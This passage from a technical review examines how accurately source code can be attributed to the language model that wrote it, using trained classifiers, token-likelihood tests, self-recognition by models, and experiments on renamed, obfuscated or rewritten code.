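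Both teams did run a check on new tasks, mainly to rule out that OpenRouter, the service they had used to reach the models, was adding hidden marks to the code. Bisztray and colleagues wrote prompts from new templates and sent them directly to OpenAI. Their classifier attributed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 code with 99% and 100% confidence. This is weak evidence, because confidence isn't accuracy and they don't say how many programs they tested.

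The check by Tihanyi and colleagues is more informative. They collected 500 JavaScript programs for unseen tasks, again directly from OpenAI, and ran a five-candidate classifier based on CodeBERT. Its accuracy was 1 to 2% lower than the 94.28% it had earlier reached on the five OpenAI models. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about two points, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to around four points. Leakage therefore can't explain much of the accuracy with five candidates. It might explain more with twenty, where remembered answers could help to separate closely related models. The researchers didn't repeat the check with twenty candidates.

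### Separating the model from the task

Guo and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT to solve 2,869 LeetCode problems in C, Go, Java and Python. They prompted each model twice for every problem and language, once forbidding comments and once requiring them, which produced 91,804 programs. To test on new tasks, they reserved all the solutions to 228 of the problems for the test set.

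Their method, the Disentangled Code Attribution Network (DCAN), tries to remove whatever the task dictates and to classify what is left. An encoder called UniXcoder first turns a program into a vector h of 768 numbers. A small network g then estimates the part of h that any model's solution to the same task would share. Call this common part c. Subtracting it leaves the specific part s:

c = g(h)

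s = h − c

Training adjusts the encoder, g and a final classifier to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = L(source) + 0.2 × L(task)

The source term is the average of −log p(y | s) over the programs in a batch, where p(y | s) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true model y given only s. It is small when s identifies the model. The task term is the average of 1 − cos(c, c′) over all pairs of programs in the batch that solve the same task, where c and c′ are the common parts of the two programs. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so this term is small when the common parts are similar. If Claude and Qwen solve the same problem, training pulls the c vectors of their programs together, and whatever distinguishes the programs has to be encoded in s.

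The left half of the table below gives accuracy on the new tasks. For the right half, the researchers trained DCAN on three languages and tested it on the fourth. Guessing would give 25%.

| Language | No comments | With comments | New language, no comments | New language, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96.16% | 97.99% | 90.26% | 94.91% |
| Go | 96.28% | 99.07% | 83.94% | 96.72% |
| Java | 93.17% | 98.23% | 84.88% | 90.33% |
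| Python | 85.28% | 98.24% | 69.70% | 93.48% |
| Average | 92.72% | 98.38% | | |

This is the best evidence that models have habits that carry over from one task to another. ChatGPT wrote the longest programs and the fewest comments. Claude tended to use long, descriptive names. In Java, where programmers conventionally write names like totalCount, DeepSeek and Qwen used forms like total_count more often than ChatGPT and Claude did. Comments help a classifier most when the programming language is new to it, presumably because a model writes comments in much the same English whether the code is in Go or Python.

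Solutions to easy problems were often harder to attribute than solutions to difficult ones. For mathematics and logic problems, accuracy was 85.42% on easy ones and 90.02% on hard ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that an easy problem has a standard solution that every model gives, while a hard one requires more choices. If they are right, a short routine function in a real code base may be close to the hardest kind of code to attribute.

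The evidence for the separation itself is much weaker. On Java without comments, classification was 93.17% accurate from s and 92.65% accurate from the original vector h, a difference of about five of the 912 programs tested. DCAN also beat GPTSniffer, a detector that the researchers adapted for attribution, by 2.1 points on the same code, but h alone beat it by 1.6 points, so most of the gain seems to come from UniXcoder.

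It is also unclear whether c contains information about the task. Classification from c alone was right 24.89% of the time, no better than guessing, and its F1 of 9.96% is the score one gets by giving every program the same label. Guo and colleagues conclude that c contains nothing specific to the model. That would be true if c described only the task, but also if it described nothing at all. The task term rewards similar c vectors for the same task and never penalises similar c vectors for different tasks, so a network that produced one fixed vector for every program would satisfy it perfectly.

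### Model families and mixed sources

Accuracy is far lower when the code comes from many sources and each class contains many models. The family task in AICD Bench, by Orel and colleagues, has twelve classes: human-written code and eleven model families. The full benchmark covers 77 models and nine programming languages, with prompts based on existing code and descriptions of functions. The best classifier they tested, the encoder ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.328, compared with 0.057 for random answers.

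Macro-F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the published confusion matrix allows a fairer comparison with the results above. It gives the share of each class that ModernBERT labelled correctly. These shares average about 34%, which is the accuracy ModernBERT would have on a test set with equal numbers from every class. Guessing would give 8%. Tihanyi and colleagues reported 86% or more for twenty individual models.

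Accuracy also varied widely around the average. ModernBERT recognised 99.6% of human-written code and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but only 7.0% of DeepSeek's. It labelled Mistral's code as IBM's Granite more often than as Mistral, and labelled more than half of Gemini's code as Gemma. Orel and colleagues think OpenAI's code was easy to recognise because the class was uniform, containing only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A family such as DeepSeek, which includes general, reasoning and coding models, may not have a single style for a classifier to learn.

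The researchers say they weren't aiming for the best possible score, so a weak classifier could be part of the explanation. Results from a competition on closely related data give some idea of how much more effort can help. The 2026 edition of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, included a task with ten model families and a human class. Human-written code made up 88.4% of the training data. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning gave 88.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.086, about what a classifier that always answered "human" would score. Giving errors on rare classes more weight in training raised macro-F1 to 0.345.

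Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 0.422 and came seventh of 34 teams. They gave rare classes more weight, fed UniXcoder the beginning and end of each long file, and averaged the predictions of three separately trained copies. Their system could barely recognise one family (F1 of at most 0.11), although three other families had less training data. The paper identifies the classes only by number. If the numbers follow the order of the paper's list of families, the hardest was DeepSeek and the easiest OpenAI, as in AICD Bench. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, adapted a method for detecting machine-written prose and report that the top systems scored well above theirs.

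*CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025), an earlier corpus, helps show which conditions lower accuracy. It labels generated code by individual model rather than by model family. Roughly half of its 500,000 or so samples are human-written code from GitHub and programming sites, and the rest came from GPT-4o and four small open models (CodeLlama, Llama 3.1, CodeQwen1.5 and Nxcode). All comments were removed. UniXcoder named the right author, human or model, 79.35% of the time. Human code raised that figure because it was so common and easy to recognise, and the average over the six classes was 69.54%.

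The main confusion was between CodeQwen1.5 and Nxcode, which is CodeQwen1.5 with further fine-tuning. The extra fine-tuning didn't change the style enough for UniXcoder to separate the two reliably, although Bisztray and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gives models much of their style. Closely related candidates and varied sources thus lower accuracy even when every model in the test also appears in the training data. AICD Bench also puts several models in each class and includes some that the classifier has never seen.

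### New models and new prompts

All of these classifiers choose from a closed set of models, and neither Bisztray and colleagues nor Tihanyi and colleagues tested them on code from a model outside that set. AICD Bench partly tests this, because its test set includes new models from known families. Averaged over all the classifiers that Orel and colleagues tried, macro-F1 was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for new ones. Always giving the most common label scored 0.054 on the full test set. The averages include several very weak classifiers, so they don't show how well the best one would do. Still, they suggest that a classifier trained on a family's older models may not recognise newer ones.

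The CoDet-M4 experiments on unseen models, subjects and languages tested whether a classifier could detect machine-written code, not whether it could name the model. On ordinary test data, UniXcoder had an F1 of 98.65% on this task. Orel and colleagues tested unseen models with 126 programs from seven generators, some of which were related to models in the training data. UniXcoder flagged 87.3% of these programs as machine-written, and CodeBERT flagged half.

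That test contained no human-written code, so it measured recall but not false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Djire later paired what appear to be the same programs with human solutions, and the two published detectors in that study labelled nearly everything as machine-written.

UniXcoder performed fairly well at detection in new programming languages, with an F1 of 88.96% on a mixture of languages missing from its training data. JavaScript was the hardest of them. Its training data consisted of whole functions and classes, and its F1 fell to 55.01% on short exercises and fragments from the middle of files. Investigators often have only a fragment of this kind. Naming the model is harder than detection, and its accuracy seems unlikely to fall any less on such code.

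Prompts varied little in the corpora with the highest accuracies. Bisztray and colleagues sent short requests for a program, and Guo and colleagues used two standard prompts, one that forbade comments and one that required them. DCAN's average accuracy differed by nearly six points between the two, even though it was trained and tested on code from the same prompt each time. A classifier that relied on comments would probably do worse on code from a user who forbids them. CoDet-M4 used a wider range of prompts and randomized the settings that control how varied the output is, but Orel and colleagues still warn that their prompts were too few to represent how people use these models.

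The corpora are also old for this field. LLM-AuthorBench, LLM-NodeJS and CoDet-M4 all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models named in AICD Bench, such as Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, are also from 2025. Guo and colleagues identify their candidate models by brand and don't specify the exact releases.

Only one test here, a small one by Barkhordar and Thapa, clearly includes models from 2026. It used short solutions to Python exercises, written by twelve models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. As a baseline for their main experiments, they trained a simple classifier on runs of two to five characters. Given two solutions to the same exercise, it had to choose which one a given model had written. All solutions to an exercise went into either the training data or the test data, so the classifier was never tested on an exercise it had seen in training.

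They then removed comments and type annotations, replaced local names with v0, v1 and so on, and regenerated the layout from the syntax tree. The classifier still scored well above chance on most pairs of models, so newer models have not all converged on one style, even in short exercises. But choosing between two known candidates, with both solutions side by side, is much easier than naming the author of a single program from a long list.

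## Attribution without a trained classifier

A trained classifier needs labelled programs from every candidate model, so its makers have to collect more whenever a company releases a new model. An investigator can avoid that work by computing how probable the code is under a suspect model, or by asking a language model who wrote it.

### Token likelihood

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and then picks one. An investigator who has the model can run it over an existing file and read off the probability it assigns to each token in the file. The product of these probabilities is the file's likelihood under that model.

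Suppose a file contains the line "total += price", and two models assign these invented probabilities to its three tokens:

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| += | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| price | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The line is nine times as likely under A as under B. Nearly all the difference comes from the names, because the operator is likely under both models. If ten lines each favoured A by nine to one, the combined ratio would be about 3.5 billion to one. Real code gives less evidence per line, since syntax and the task determine much of it, but the evidence still accumulates with length.

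Products of many probabilities become extremely small, so researchers usually take the average of −log p over the tokens, called log-perplexity. Here it is 0.57 for A and 1.30 for B. A lower value means the model assigns the text a higher probability per token.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, compute a text's log-perplexity under every candidate model and attribute the text to the model with the lowest value. They prove that the chance of an error falls exponentially with the length of the text, as long as the candidates' probabilities differ by some minimum amount. They tested the method on 300-token passages of English prose by four open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen). For each model, the test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' passages to it. The test missed at most 4% of each model's own passages, except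 for Llama 3, where it missed 10% of encyclopedia passages and 14% of news passages, probably because Llama 2 is closely related.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest value works only if the true author is among the candidates. When the alternative author is unknown, Radvand and colleagues compare a text's log-perplexity with the value expected if the suspected model had written it. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the tokens it generates at that step have an average surprise of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. Text by another author usually scores higher. They tested this only against human writing, so it is unclear how well it would rule out another model. With at most 1% of human texts flagged, the test recognised between 72% and 100% of machine-written ones. The lowest figure was for encyclopedia passages, where the facts leave little choice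 of words, and routine code may have the same problem.

These experiments also assume that the investigator knows the prompt, which rarely comes with a file found in a code base. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for detecting machine-written code. They measured the uncertainty of an open model's next-token predictions, using CodeLlama on short Python solutions. Without the task, this uncertainty hardly separated human from machine code, with an average ROC AUC of 0.56 over seven generators. The average rose to 0.92 when they used CodeLlama to guess the task from the code, put the guess before the code, and left comments out of the score. An investigator can partly make up for a missing prompt this way, but telling two models apart is harder than telling a model from a person,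 and a guessed task won't include a user's instructions about style.

### Anubis

Canonne and colleagues built a tool, Anubis, for their batch form of verification. It treats the suspect model as a probability distribution over all possible programs and tests whether a batch of code looks like a set of draws from that distribution. The user must be able to generate new samples from the suspect and to obtain its probability for any given text. No code from other candidates is necessary. The test has five steps:

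1. Generate as many new samples from the suspect as there are in the batch.
2. Compute the suspect's probability for every program in both sets.
3. Sort the programs into buckets by probability. One bucket holds programs with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, the next those between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on.
4. Compare how the two sets spread over the buckets, and reject the suspect if they differ too much.
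5. Within each bucket, compare how often each exact program occurs in the two sets, and again reject the suspect if they differ too much.

The last step is necessary because two models can fill the buckets equally while writing different programs. If a program occurs x times in the batch and y times in the new samples, it contributes this amount to the bucket's total:

((x − y)² − x − y) / (x + y)

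A program that occurs nine times in the batch and once in the new samples adds 5.4, which counts against the suspect. One that occurs five times in each adds −1. One that occurs once in the batch and never in the new samples adds 0, so this step provides no evidence when all the files in the batch are different.

Canonne and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the test can distinguish a batch whose source is very close to the suspect from one whose source is far from it, with probability at least 4/5. The guarantee doesn't extend to realistic batches, because the number of samples it requires grows at least with the square root of the number of possible programs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and the square root of that is 50,000. The proof also assumes that the suspect spreads its probability fairly evenly over all possible programs,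 whereas a useful coding model concentrates it on sensible ones.

The evidence for the practical tool, Anubis, is therefore experimental. The researchers took 164 short Python exercises and collected 2,000 answers to each from three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They treated DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma as the suspected sources and mixed their answers with Stable Code's in varying proportions. Anubis reached a ROC AUC above 0.9 when distinguishing batches in which the suspected model wrote at least 90% of the code from batches in which it wrote at most 30%. Scores were lower when the gap was narrower.

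Each of those batches held 2,000 answers to one known prompt. A company's code base might hold 2,000 files, but each would come from a different, unrecorded prompt, and few would be identical. An investigator would have to guess every prompt before generating samples to compare. The experiment is closer to checking whether an online service runs the model it advertises, since a customer can send it the same prompt 2,000 times. Anubis also can't determine whether an individual file came from the model, because a batch can pass even if some of its files came from elsewhere.

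### Hidden probabilities

Anyone can compute likelihoods for a model whose weights are public. For commercial models, whether this is possible depends on the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 of the 710 model endpoints that responded on OpenRouter (23%) returned token probabilities. These endpoints listed at most the 20 most likely tokens, so the token in the investigator's file may not be included. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that some providers also return probabilities only for text that the model generates, not for text that a user supplies.

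Access to models' probabilities has been shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for 3.0 Pro or later models, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

A tester can estimate the probabilities by having the model continue the text from each position many times and counting how often it produces the token that actually comes next in the text. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per position worked nearly as well as exact probabilities in most of their settings. A 300-token function would need 300,000 samples, from a service that lets users continue a file from any point. The provider has the exact probabilities, so it could run the test with far less computation.

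### Asking a language model

Asking a model who wrote a file requires no token probabilities, and early results on code by human programmers were encouraging. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 200 pairs of C++ contest solutions and asked whether the same person had written both. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and GPT-4o 88.5%. Both had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.78, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the weaker models, Llama 2 7B answered "same author" for almost every pair, while GPT-3.5 usually answered "different authors".

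Choi and colleagues then gave the models one to three labelled samples from each of three to ten candidates and let them answer that none matched. Gemini's best accuracy was 88.5% and GPT-4o's was 71.5%. For 500 GitHub authors, they ran a knockout tournament in which the model picked the most similar author from each small group and the winners were compared in the next round. With one sample per author, this found the right person about 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Each author's files came from repositories with a single contributor, so a project's subject may have helped identify its author.

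In those tests the models always had two pieces of code to compare. Barkhordar and Thapa gave no reference samples, so a model had to rely on whatever it had learned in training about its own style or another model's. In their pairwise task, a model saw its own solution to a short Python exercise beside another model's and had to choose its own. They tested 14 combinations, including these:

| Model asked | Other author | Correct | Own solution longer |
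|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3% | 5% |

Accuracy correlates with the last column at 0.93 over all 14 combinations. In 12 of them, the model chose the longer solution more than half the time. Models that write long, documented code therefore seem to recognise their own work, while DeepSeek, which writes short code, scored below chance against every opponent. On GPT-5's pairs with Grok, always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time, well above GPT-5's score.

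To test whether the wording of the question mattered, Barkhordar and Thapa also used a paraphrased prompt that told the models to think about how they usually structure code, name variables, handle edge cases and document functions. Against GPT-5's code, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 39.0% and DeepSeek's from 30.5% to 40.2%, while Gemini's fell from 50.0% to 48.3%. None beat chance. Individual answers were less stable than these averages, since the models made the same choice under both prompts on only 57% to 75% of the pairs.

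Models given a single solution and asked whether they had written it had no second solution to compare for length. Balanced accuracy across 15 combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%, where 50% is chance. Only two results, both Grok's, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models differed mainly in how often they answered "yes". Claude Haiku did so for at most 6% of solutions, whoever had written them, and Gemini for 58% to 88%.

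### Naming another model

A model might identify other models' styles more accurately than its own. Barkhordar and Thapa showed a judge model two solutions, named the two models that had written them, and asked which solution one of those models wrote. Grok-Code-Fast-1 correctly distinguished Claude Haiku's code from DeepSeek's 81.6% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 89.0%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.3% when asked for Claude's solution and 27.1% when asked for DeepSeek's. It chose the same solution for both questions on 90% of the pairs.

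When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with the other written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the judge was distinguishing the two styles but attributing them to the wrong models. Opus hardly ever wrote docstrings for these exercises, and choosing the solution without one would have been right 98.4% of the time. The judge attributed the documented code to Claude instead, which would have been a sensible guess for Claude Haiku. It may have had a stereotype of the Claude family, or it may have credited the more polished code to the model it considered stronger. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

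GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat the simple rules in one comparison, distinguishing Gemini 2.5 Flash's code from GPT-5's 76.2% of the time, while the best rule scored 52.9%. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, so familiarity with GPT-5's style may have helped.

The first version of the prompt mistakenly revealed the answers by listing the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and eight of ten runs scored between 86% and 99%. The researchers discarded those runs and randomised the order of the names.

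### Removing the surface cues

To test whether the models were relying on anything deeper, Barkhordar and Thapa repeated 12 of the pairwise and named-model tests on code normalized to remove comments, type annotations and original local names. Ten of the 12 accuracies fell between 43.6% and 57.8%, none significantly different from chance. GPT-5's score against Grok dropped from 81.9% to 45.2%, and the 76.2% result to 57.8%. The remaining two of the 12 accuracies stayed below chance because the judges still tended to choose the longer solution.

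A simple trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's normalized solutions from Grok's 93.9% of the time. The models showed no sign of using this remaining evidence in their answers, but the tests were too small to rule out a modest ability, with margins of error extending as far as 14 points from chance.

One reason may be that models are poor at predicting their own habits. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which a model estimated a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions. The code called one in one of five attempts.

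*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that tested 21 models on coding tasks and three kinds of prose. It also found that models tend to claim whichever text they consider better. But the researchers estimated that most models would still score somewhat above chance, even on single texts, when the other model had the same rating in a public ranking. Those estimates pool code with prose. The researchers also didn't control for length or correctness, so surface cues could account for part of the above-chance accuracy.

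### Evidence about a single file

Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of having written a file. Grok's best result on single solutions was on data-science exercises, where it answered "yes" for 89% of its own code and 72% of other models' code. At those rates, a "yes" from Grok would raise the probability that Grok wrote the file only from 20% to about 24%. A "no" would lower it to about 9%, but Grok rarely answered "no". GPT-5 never answered "yes", so its answer would leave the probability that GPT-5 wrote the file at 20%.

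A likelihood test could do much better. If it recognised 96% of a suspect's files and wrongly attributed 2% of other files to that suspect, a match would raise the probability that the suspect wrote the file from 20% to about 92%. Radvand and colleagues typically measured rates like these on prose, but the weights were public, the prompts were known and the true author was always among the candidates. A short source file with an unknown prompt would probably give weaker evidence.

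## Attribution after code is renamed, obfuscated or rewritten

Code often changes between when a model writes it and when someone tries to attribute it. An editor reformats it, a build tool shortens its names, or a second model rewrites it. Some people alter code to hide its origin or make it look like someone else's. These changes remove different kinds of evidence, so a classifier that remains accurate after one may fail after another.

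### Formatting and comments

An automatic formatter removes little besides the author's layout. Deleting the comments removes more evidence of which model wrote the code, because comments are the least constrained part of a program.

Comments matter a great deal for detection. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) compared human-written and machine-written code and found significant differences in 72% to 89% of the features measured, depending on the model and whether the samples were functions or classes. The differences were particularly strong in blank lines and the ratio of comment lines to code lines.

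Naming the model depends less on comments, since BERT could still attribute most of the C programs that Bisztray and colleagues collected without them.

### Mangling

Web developers routinely mangle JavaScript so that pages load faster. The tool replaces local names with one or two letters and usually deletes comments and unnecessary whitespace as well. Suppose a model writes these three lines inside a function that receives a list called invoices:

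```js
const unpaidInvoices = invoices.filter((invoice) => invoice.status === "unpaid"); // skip settled ones
if (unpaidInvoices.length === 0) throw new Error("No unpaid invoices found");
return unpaidInvoices.map((invoice) => invoice.total);
```

After mangling they look like this, except that a real tool would also remove the line breaks:

```js
const t=n.filter(e=>e.status==="unpaid");
if(t.length===0)throw new Error("No unpaid invoices found");
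return t.map(e=>e.total);
```

| Feature | After mangling |
|---|---|
| Layout and comments | Gone |
| Local names (unpaidInvoices, invoice) | Replaced with single letters |
| Property names (status, length, total) | Unchanged |
| Library calls (filter, map, Error) | Unchanged |
| String literals (the text in quotation marks) | Unchanged |
| Keywords and operators | Unchanged |
| Syntax tree | Same node types, same shape |
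| Control flow and data flow | Unchanged |

A reader can still see that the model chose to filter the list instead of looping over it, to check for an empty result, to throw an error and to word the message in a particular way. Some tools also shorten expressions, which changes a few nodes of the syntax tree.

Tihanyi and colleagues made several altered versions of each of their 50,000 JavaScript programs. The table shows accuracy with twenty candidate models, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The last column is for programs that one tool obfuscated and another partly restored.

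| Classifier | Original | Mangled | Deobfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-JSA | 85.95% | 83.61% | 79.94% |
| Longformer | 86.79% | 80.78% | 78.15% |
| CodeBERT | 85.87% | 81.28% | 75.46% |
| BERT | 81.99% | 76.61% | 72.61% |
| XGBoost | 75.78% | 73.29% | 72.98% |
| Random forest | 68.25% | 66.93% | 66.35% |

Mangling lowered CodeT5-JSA's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Accuracy fell more among the five OpenAI models, from 95.76% to 90.02%, which raised the number of errors from 106 to about 250 in 2,500 programs. Closely related models may differ mostly in the details that mangling removes.

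The researchers got nearly identical results on minified code, which had lost its comments and layout but kept its names. Shortening the names as well therefore seems to do little further harm to attribution. One reason may be that CodeT5-JSA processes only the first 512 tokens of a file. Long names take up several tokens each, so shortening them fits more of the program within that limit, which could make up for some of the lost evidence.

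The researchers trained a separate classifier on each version of the code, so the one tested on mangled programs had also been trained on them. An investigator with a mangled file could do the same with little effort by running a similar tool over the training data. The results don't show how well a classifier trained on ordinary source code would handle a mangled file.

### Obfuscation and deobfuscation

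Obfuscation removes much of the evidence that mangling leaves intact. An obfuscator can encode the strings, so the wording of error messages no longer appears in the file. It can also flatten the control flow by cutting a function into pieces and adding code that selects which piece runs next. The syntax tree then partly reflects how the obfuscator structures code instead of how the model does.

Tihanyi and colleagues state that obfuscation lowers accuracy because it greatly increases the number of tokens. This is plausible, since the first 512 tokens of an obfuscated file may contain little of what the model wrote. But their paper gives no accuracy for obfuscated code. They cite an earlier study that attributed obfuscated code to human programmers with about 93% accuracy.

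The missing figure also makes the results for deobfuscated code hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that accuracy "recovers substantially" once a tool has restored some of the structure, but measuring a recovery requires knowing how low accuracy fell. The table does show that every classifier listed was less accurate on deobfuscated programs than on mangled ones. CodeBERT lost more than ten points compared with the originals.

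The design of the classifier affected accuracy as much as the state of the code did. Replacing the final layers from the earlier C study with redesigned ones raised accuracy on deobfuscated programs from 72% to 79.94%, a bigger change than the six-point difference between CodeT5-JSA's results on deobfuscated and original code. The paper's introduction gives 93% for mangled code, which is higher than any result for mangled code in its main table.

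### What the classifiers rely on

Tihanyi and colleagues take these results as evidence that their classifiers rely more on syntax and data flow than on token frequencies.

The JavaScript study's own XGBoost results count against this. XGBoost received only the weighted frequencies of at most 400 tokens, with no information about token order, the syntax tree or data flow. On mangled code, it still identified the correct model out of twenty 73% of the time, a drop of only 2.5 points. On deobfuscated code it lost 2.8 points, less than half of CodeT5-JSA's loss, and did slightly better than BERT. Token frequencies do reflect structure indirectly, because a model that writes more if statements uses the word "if" more often. But a classifier can evidently withstand mangling without analysing structure, by counting the keywords, library calls and other tokens that mangling leaves in place.

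The similarity measurements are also inconclusive. The gap between same-model and different-model similarity was about as large for word sequences as for data flow, and smaller for syntax. The researchers don't report how the gaps change after mangling.

A more direct test would be to train a classifier on syntax trees with the names and strings removed. The dataset includes a syntax tree for every program, but the researchers didn't train on these, citing limited computing power. The closest evidence comes from detecting machine-written code, for which Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, trained a neural network on syntax trees alone. Its average F1 over six groups of programming languages was 77%, compared with 99% for their text encoders. Combining the tree with a text encoder improved the results only marginally.

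In *CodeMirage*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared two otherwise similar detectors and found that the one using syntax trees did slightly better than the one using source text. They suggest that trees are less sensitive to changes in names and formatting. However, a syntax tree normally includes names and strings in its leaves, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

Structural features are not necessarily robust. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) examined detectors that decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, a different task from attribution that uses similar methods. Some detectors worked on tokens, others on trees or graphs. After rewrites that preserved the code's behaviour, F1 fell in all 27 combinations of detector and dataset that the study evaluated in full. Detectors with similar scores on the original code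 often scored very differently afterwards, so a high score on unmodified code is a poor guide to robustness.

How much obfuscation attribution can survive depends on which features the classifiers use. If they rely mostly on strings and library calls, encoding the strings could remove much of the evidence, but if they rely mostly on data flow, attribution should survive much heavier obfuscation. The JavaScript study shows that enough evidence survives mangling to identify the model, but not which evidence that is.

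### Rewriting by another model

A second model that rewrites the code can change everything that mangling leaves unchanged, including the wording of strings, the choice of library calls and the division into functions. That model also becomes an author of the code, so an investigator may want to identify it.

In *Detection of LLM-Paraphrased Code and Identification of the Responsible LLM*, Park, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied human-written code that language models had rewritten. Their dataset contains 4,271 files from GitHub repositories created in 2019, before language models could write much code. GPT-3.5, Gemini-Pro, WizardCoder and DeepSeek-Coder each rewrote every file, and the researchers discarded the rewrites most similar to the originals.

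Their classifier, LPcodedec, computes ten measures of style for both the original file and the rewrite, including the share of comment lines, average variable name length, nesting depth and how consistently the functions follow one naming convention. A small neural network uses the twenty numbers to predict which model wrote the rewrite. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on token frequencies. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, where guessing would score about 25.

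| Language | LPcodedec | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| C | 43.13 | 37.30 |
| C++ | 39.36 | 35.12 |
| Java | 45.19 | 37.44 |
| Python | 42.41 | 37.82 |

These scores are low, even though LPcodedec had the human original for comparison, which an investigator would often lack. GPT-3.5 was the easiest model to recognise and WizardCoder the hardest. LPcodedec most often misattributed WizardCoder's code to DeepSeek-Coder.

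Ten measures is a small number, and an encoder might have done better, but the method can't fully explain the result. XGBoost, using only token frequencies, chose correctly among five OpenAI models 88.72% of the time when the models wrote JavaScript from scratch. It is a different kind of classifier and had more programs per model, but the difference in accuracy is large. A model that rewrites a file starts from someone else's decisions, so its own habits have fewer opportunities to appear.

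Other results from Park and colleagues support this explanation by showing that the rewrites kept much of the originals' structure. They tested whether a machine-written file could be recognised as a rewrite of a particular human file, using equal numbers of true and false pairs. Counting the edits needed to turn one file's syntax tree into the other's gave an F1 of 87 to 88 in all four languages, while answering "yes" every time would have scored about 67.

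*Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) tested rewrites by three newer models using software birthmarks, which here are sets of short sequences extracted from a program. Rewrites by all three also remained recognisable as copies. Those by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to match to their originals, yet that model also produced the fewest programs that failed to compile. Matching a rewrite to its source is useful in a plagiarism case but doesn't identify the model that rewrote it.

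When one model rewrites another's code, the structure may still resemble the first model's work while the names and comments resemble the second's. A classifier trained on unedited programs might attribute the result to either model. Park and colleagues didn't test this case, because all their original programs were written by humans. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers that could still distinguish prose by GPT, Claude and Gemini after it was rewritten and translated. But the survey also lists rewriting among the conditions that make this kind of attribution harder, and the results may not carry over to code, which offers less choice of words than prose.

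### Detecting rewritten code

Researchers have studied detection after rewriting more thoroughly than attribution. For *CodeMirage*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 human-written files in each of ten programming languages. Ten models from six companies each wrote a new version of every file from a summary, and then paraphrased what they had written. The paraphrasing changed names, formatting and logic. The researchers trained ten detectors on human code and one model's unparaphrased code, and tested them under four conditions:

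1. New code by the same model.
2. Paraphrased code by the same model.
3. Code by other models.
4. Paraphrased code by other models.

*CodeMirage* is a benchmark of ten detectors, but Bisztray and colleagues make it sound like a single detector when they summarise the result as a fall in F1 from 0.95 to 0.65 between the first condition and the last. The scores of 0.65 to 0.70 in the last condition are averages over all ten, including several weak ones, so the summary may compare one good detector's score with the average of all ten.

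Even so, an average of 0.65 to 0.70 is very poor. Flagging every file would score about the same on balanced test sets like these. The researchers also measured how much machine-written code the detectors caught when allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% or 1% of human files. All ten caught far less, and the researchers conclude that the detectors are impractical under such limits.

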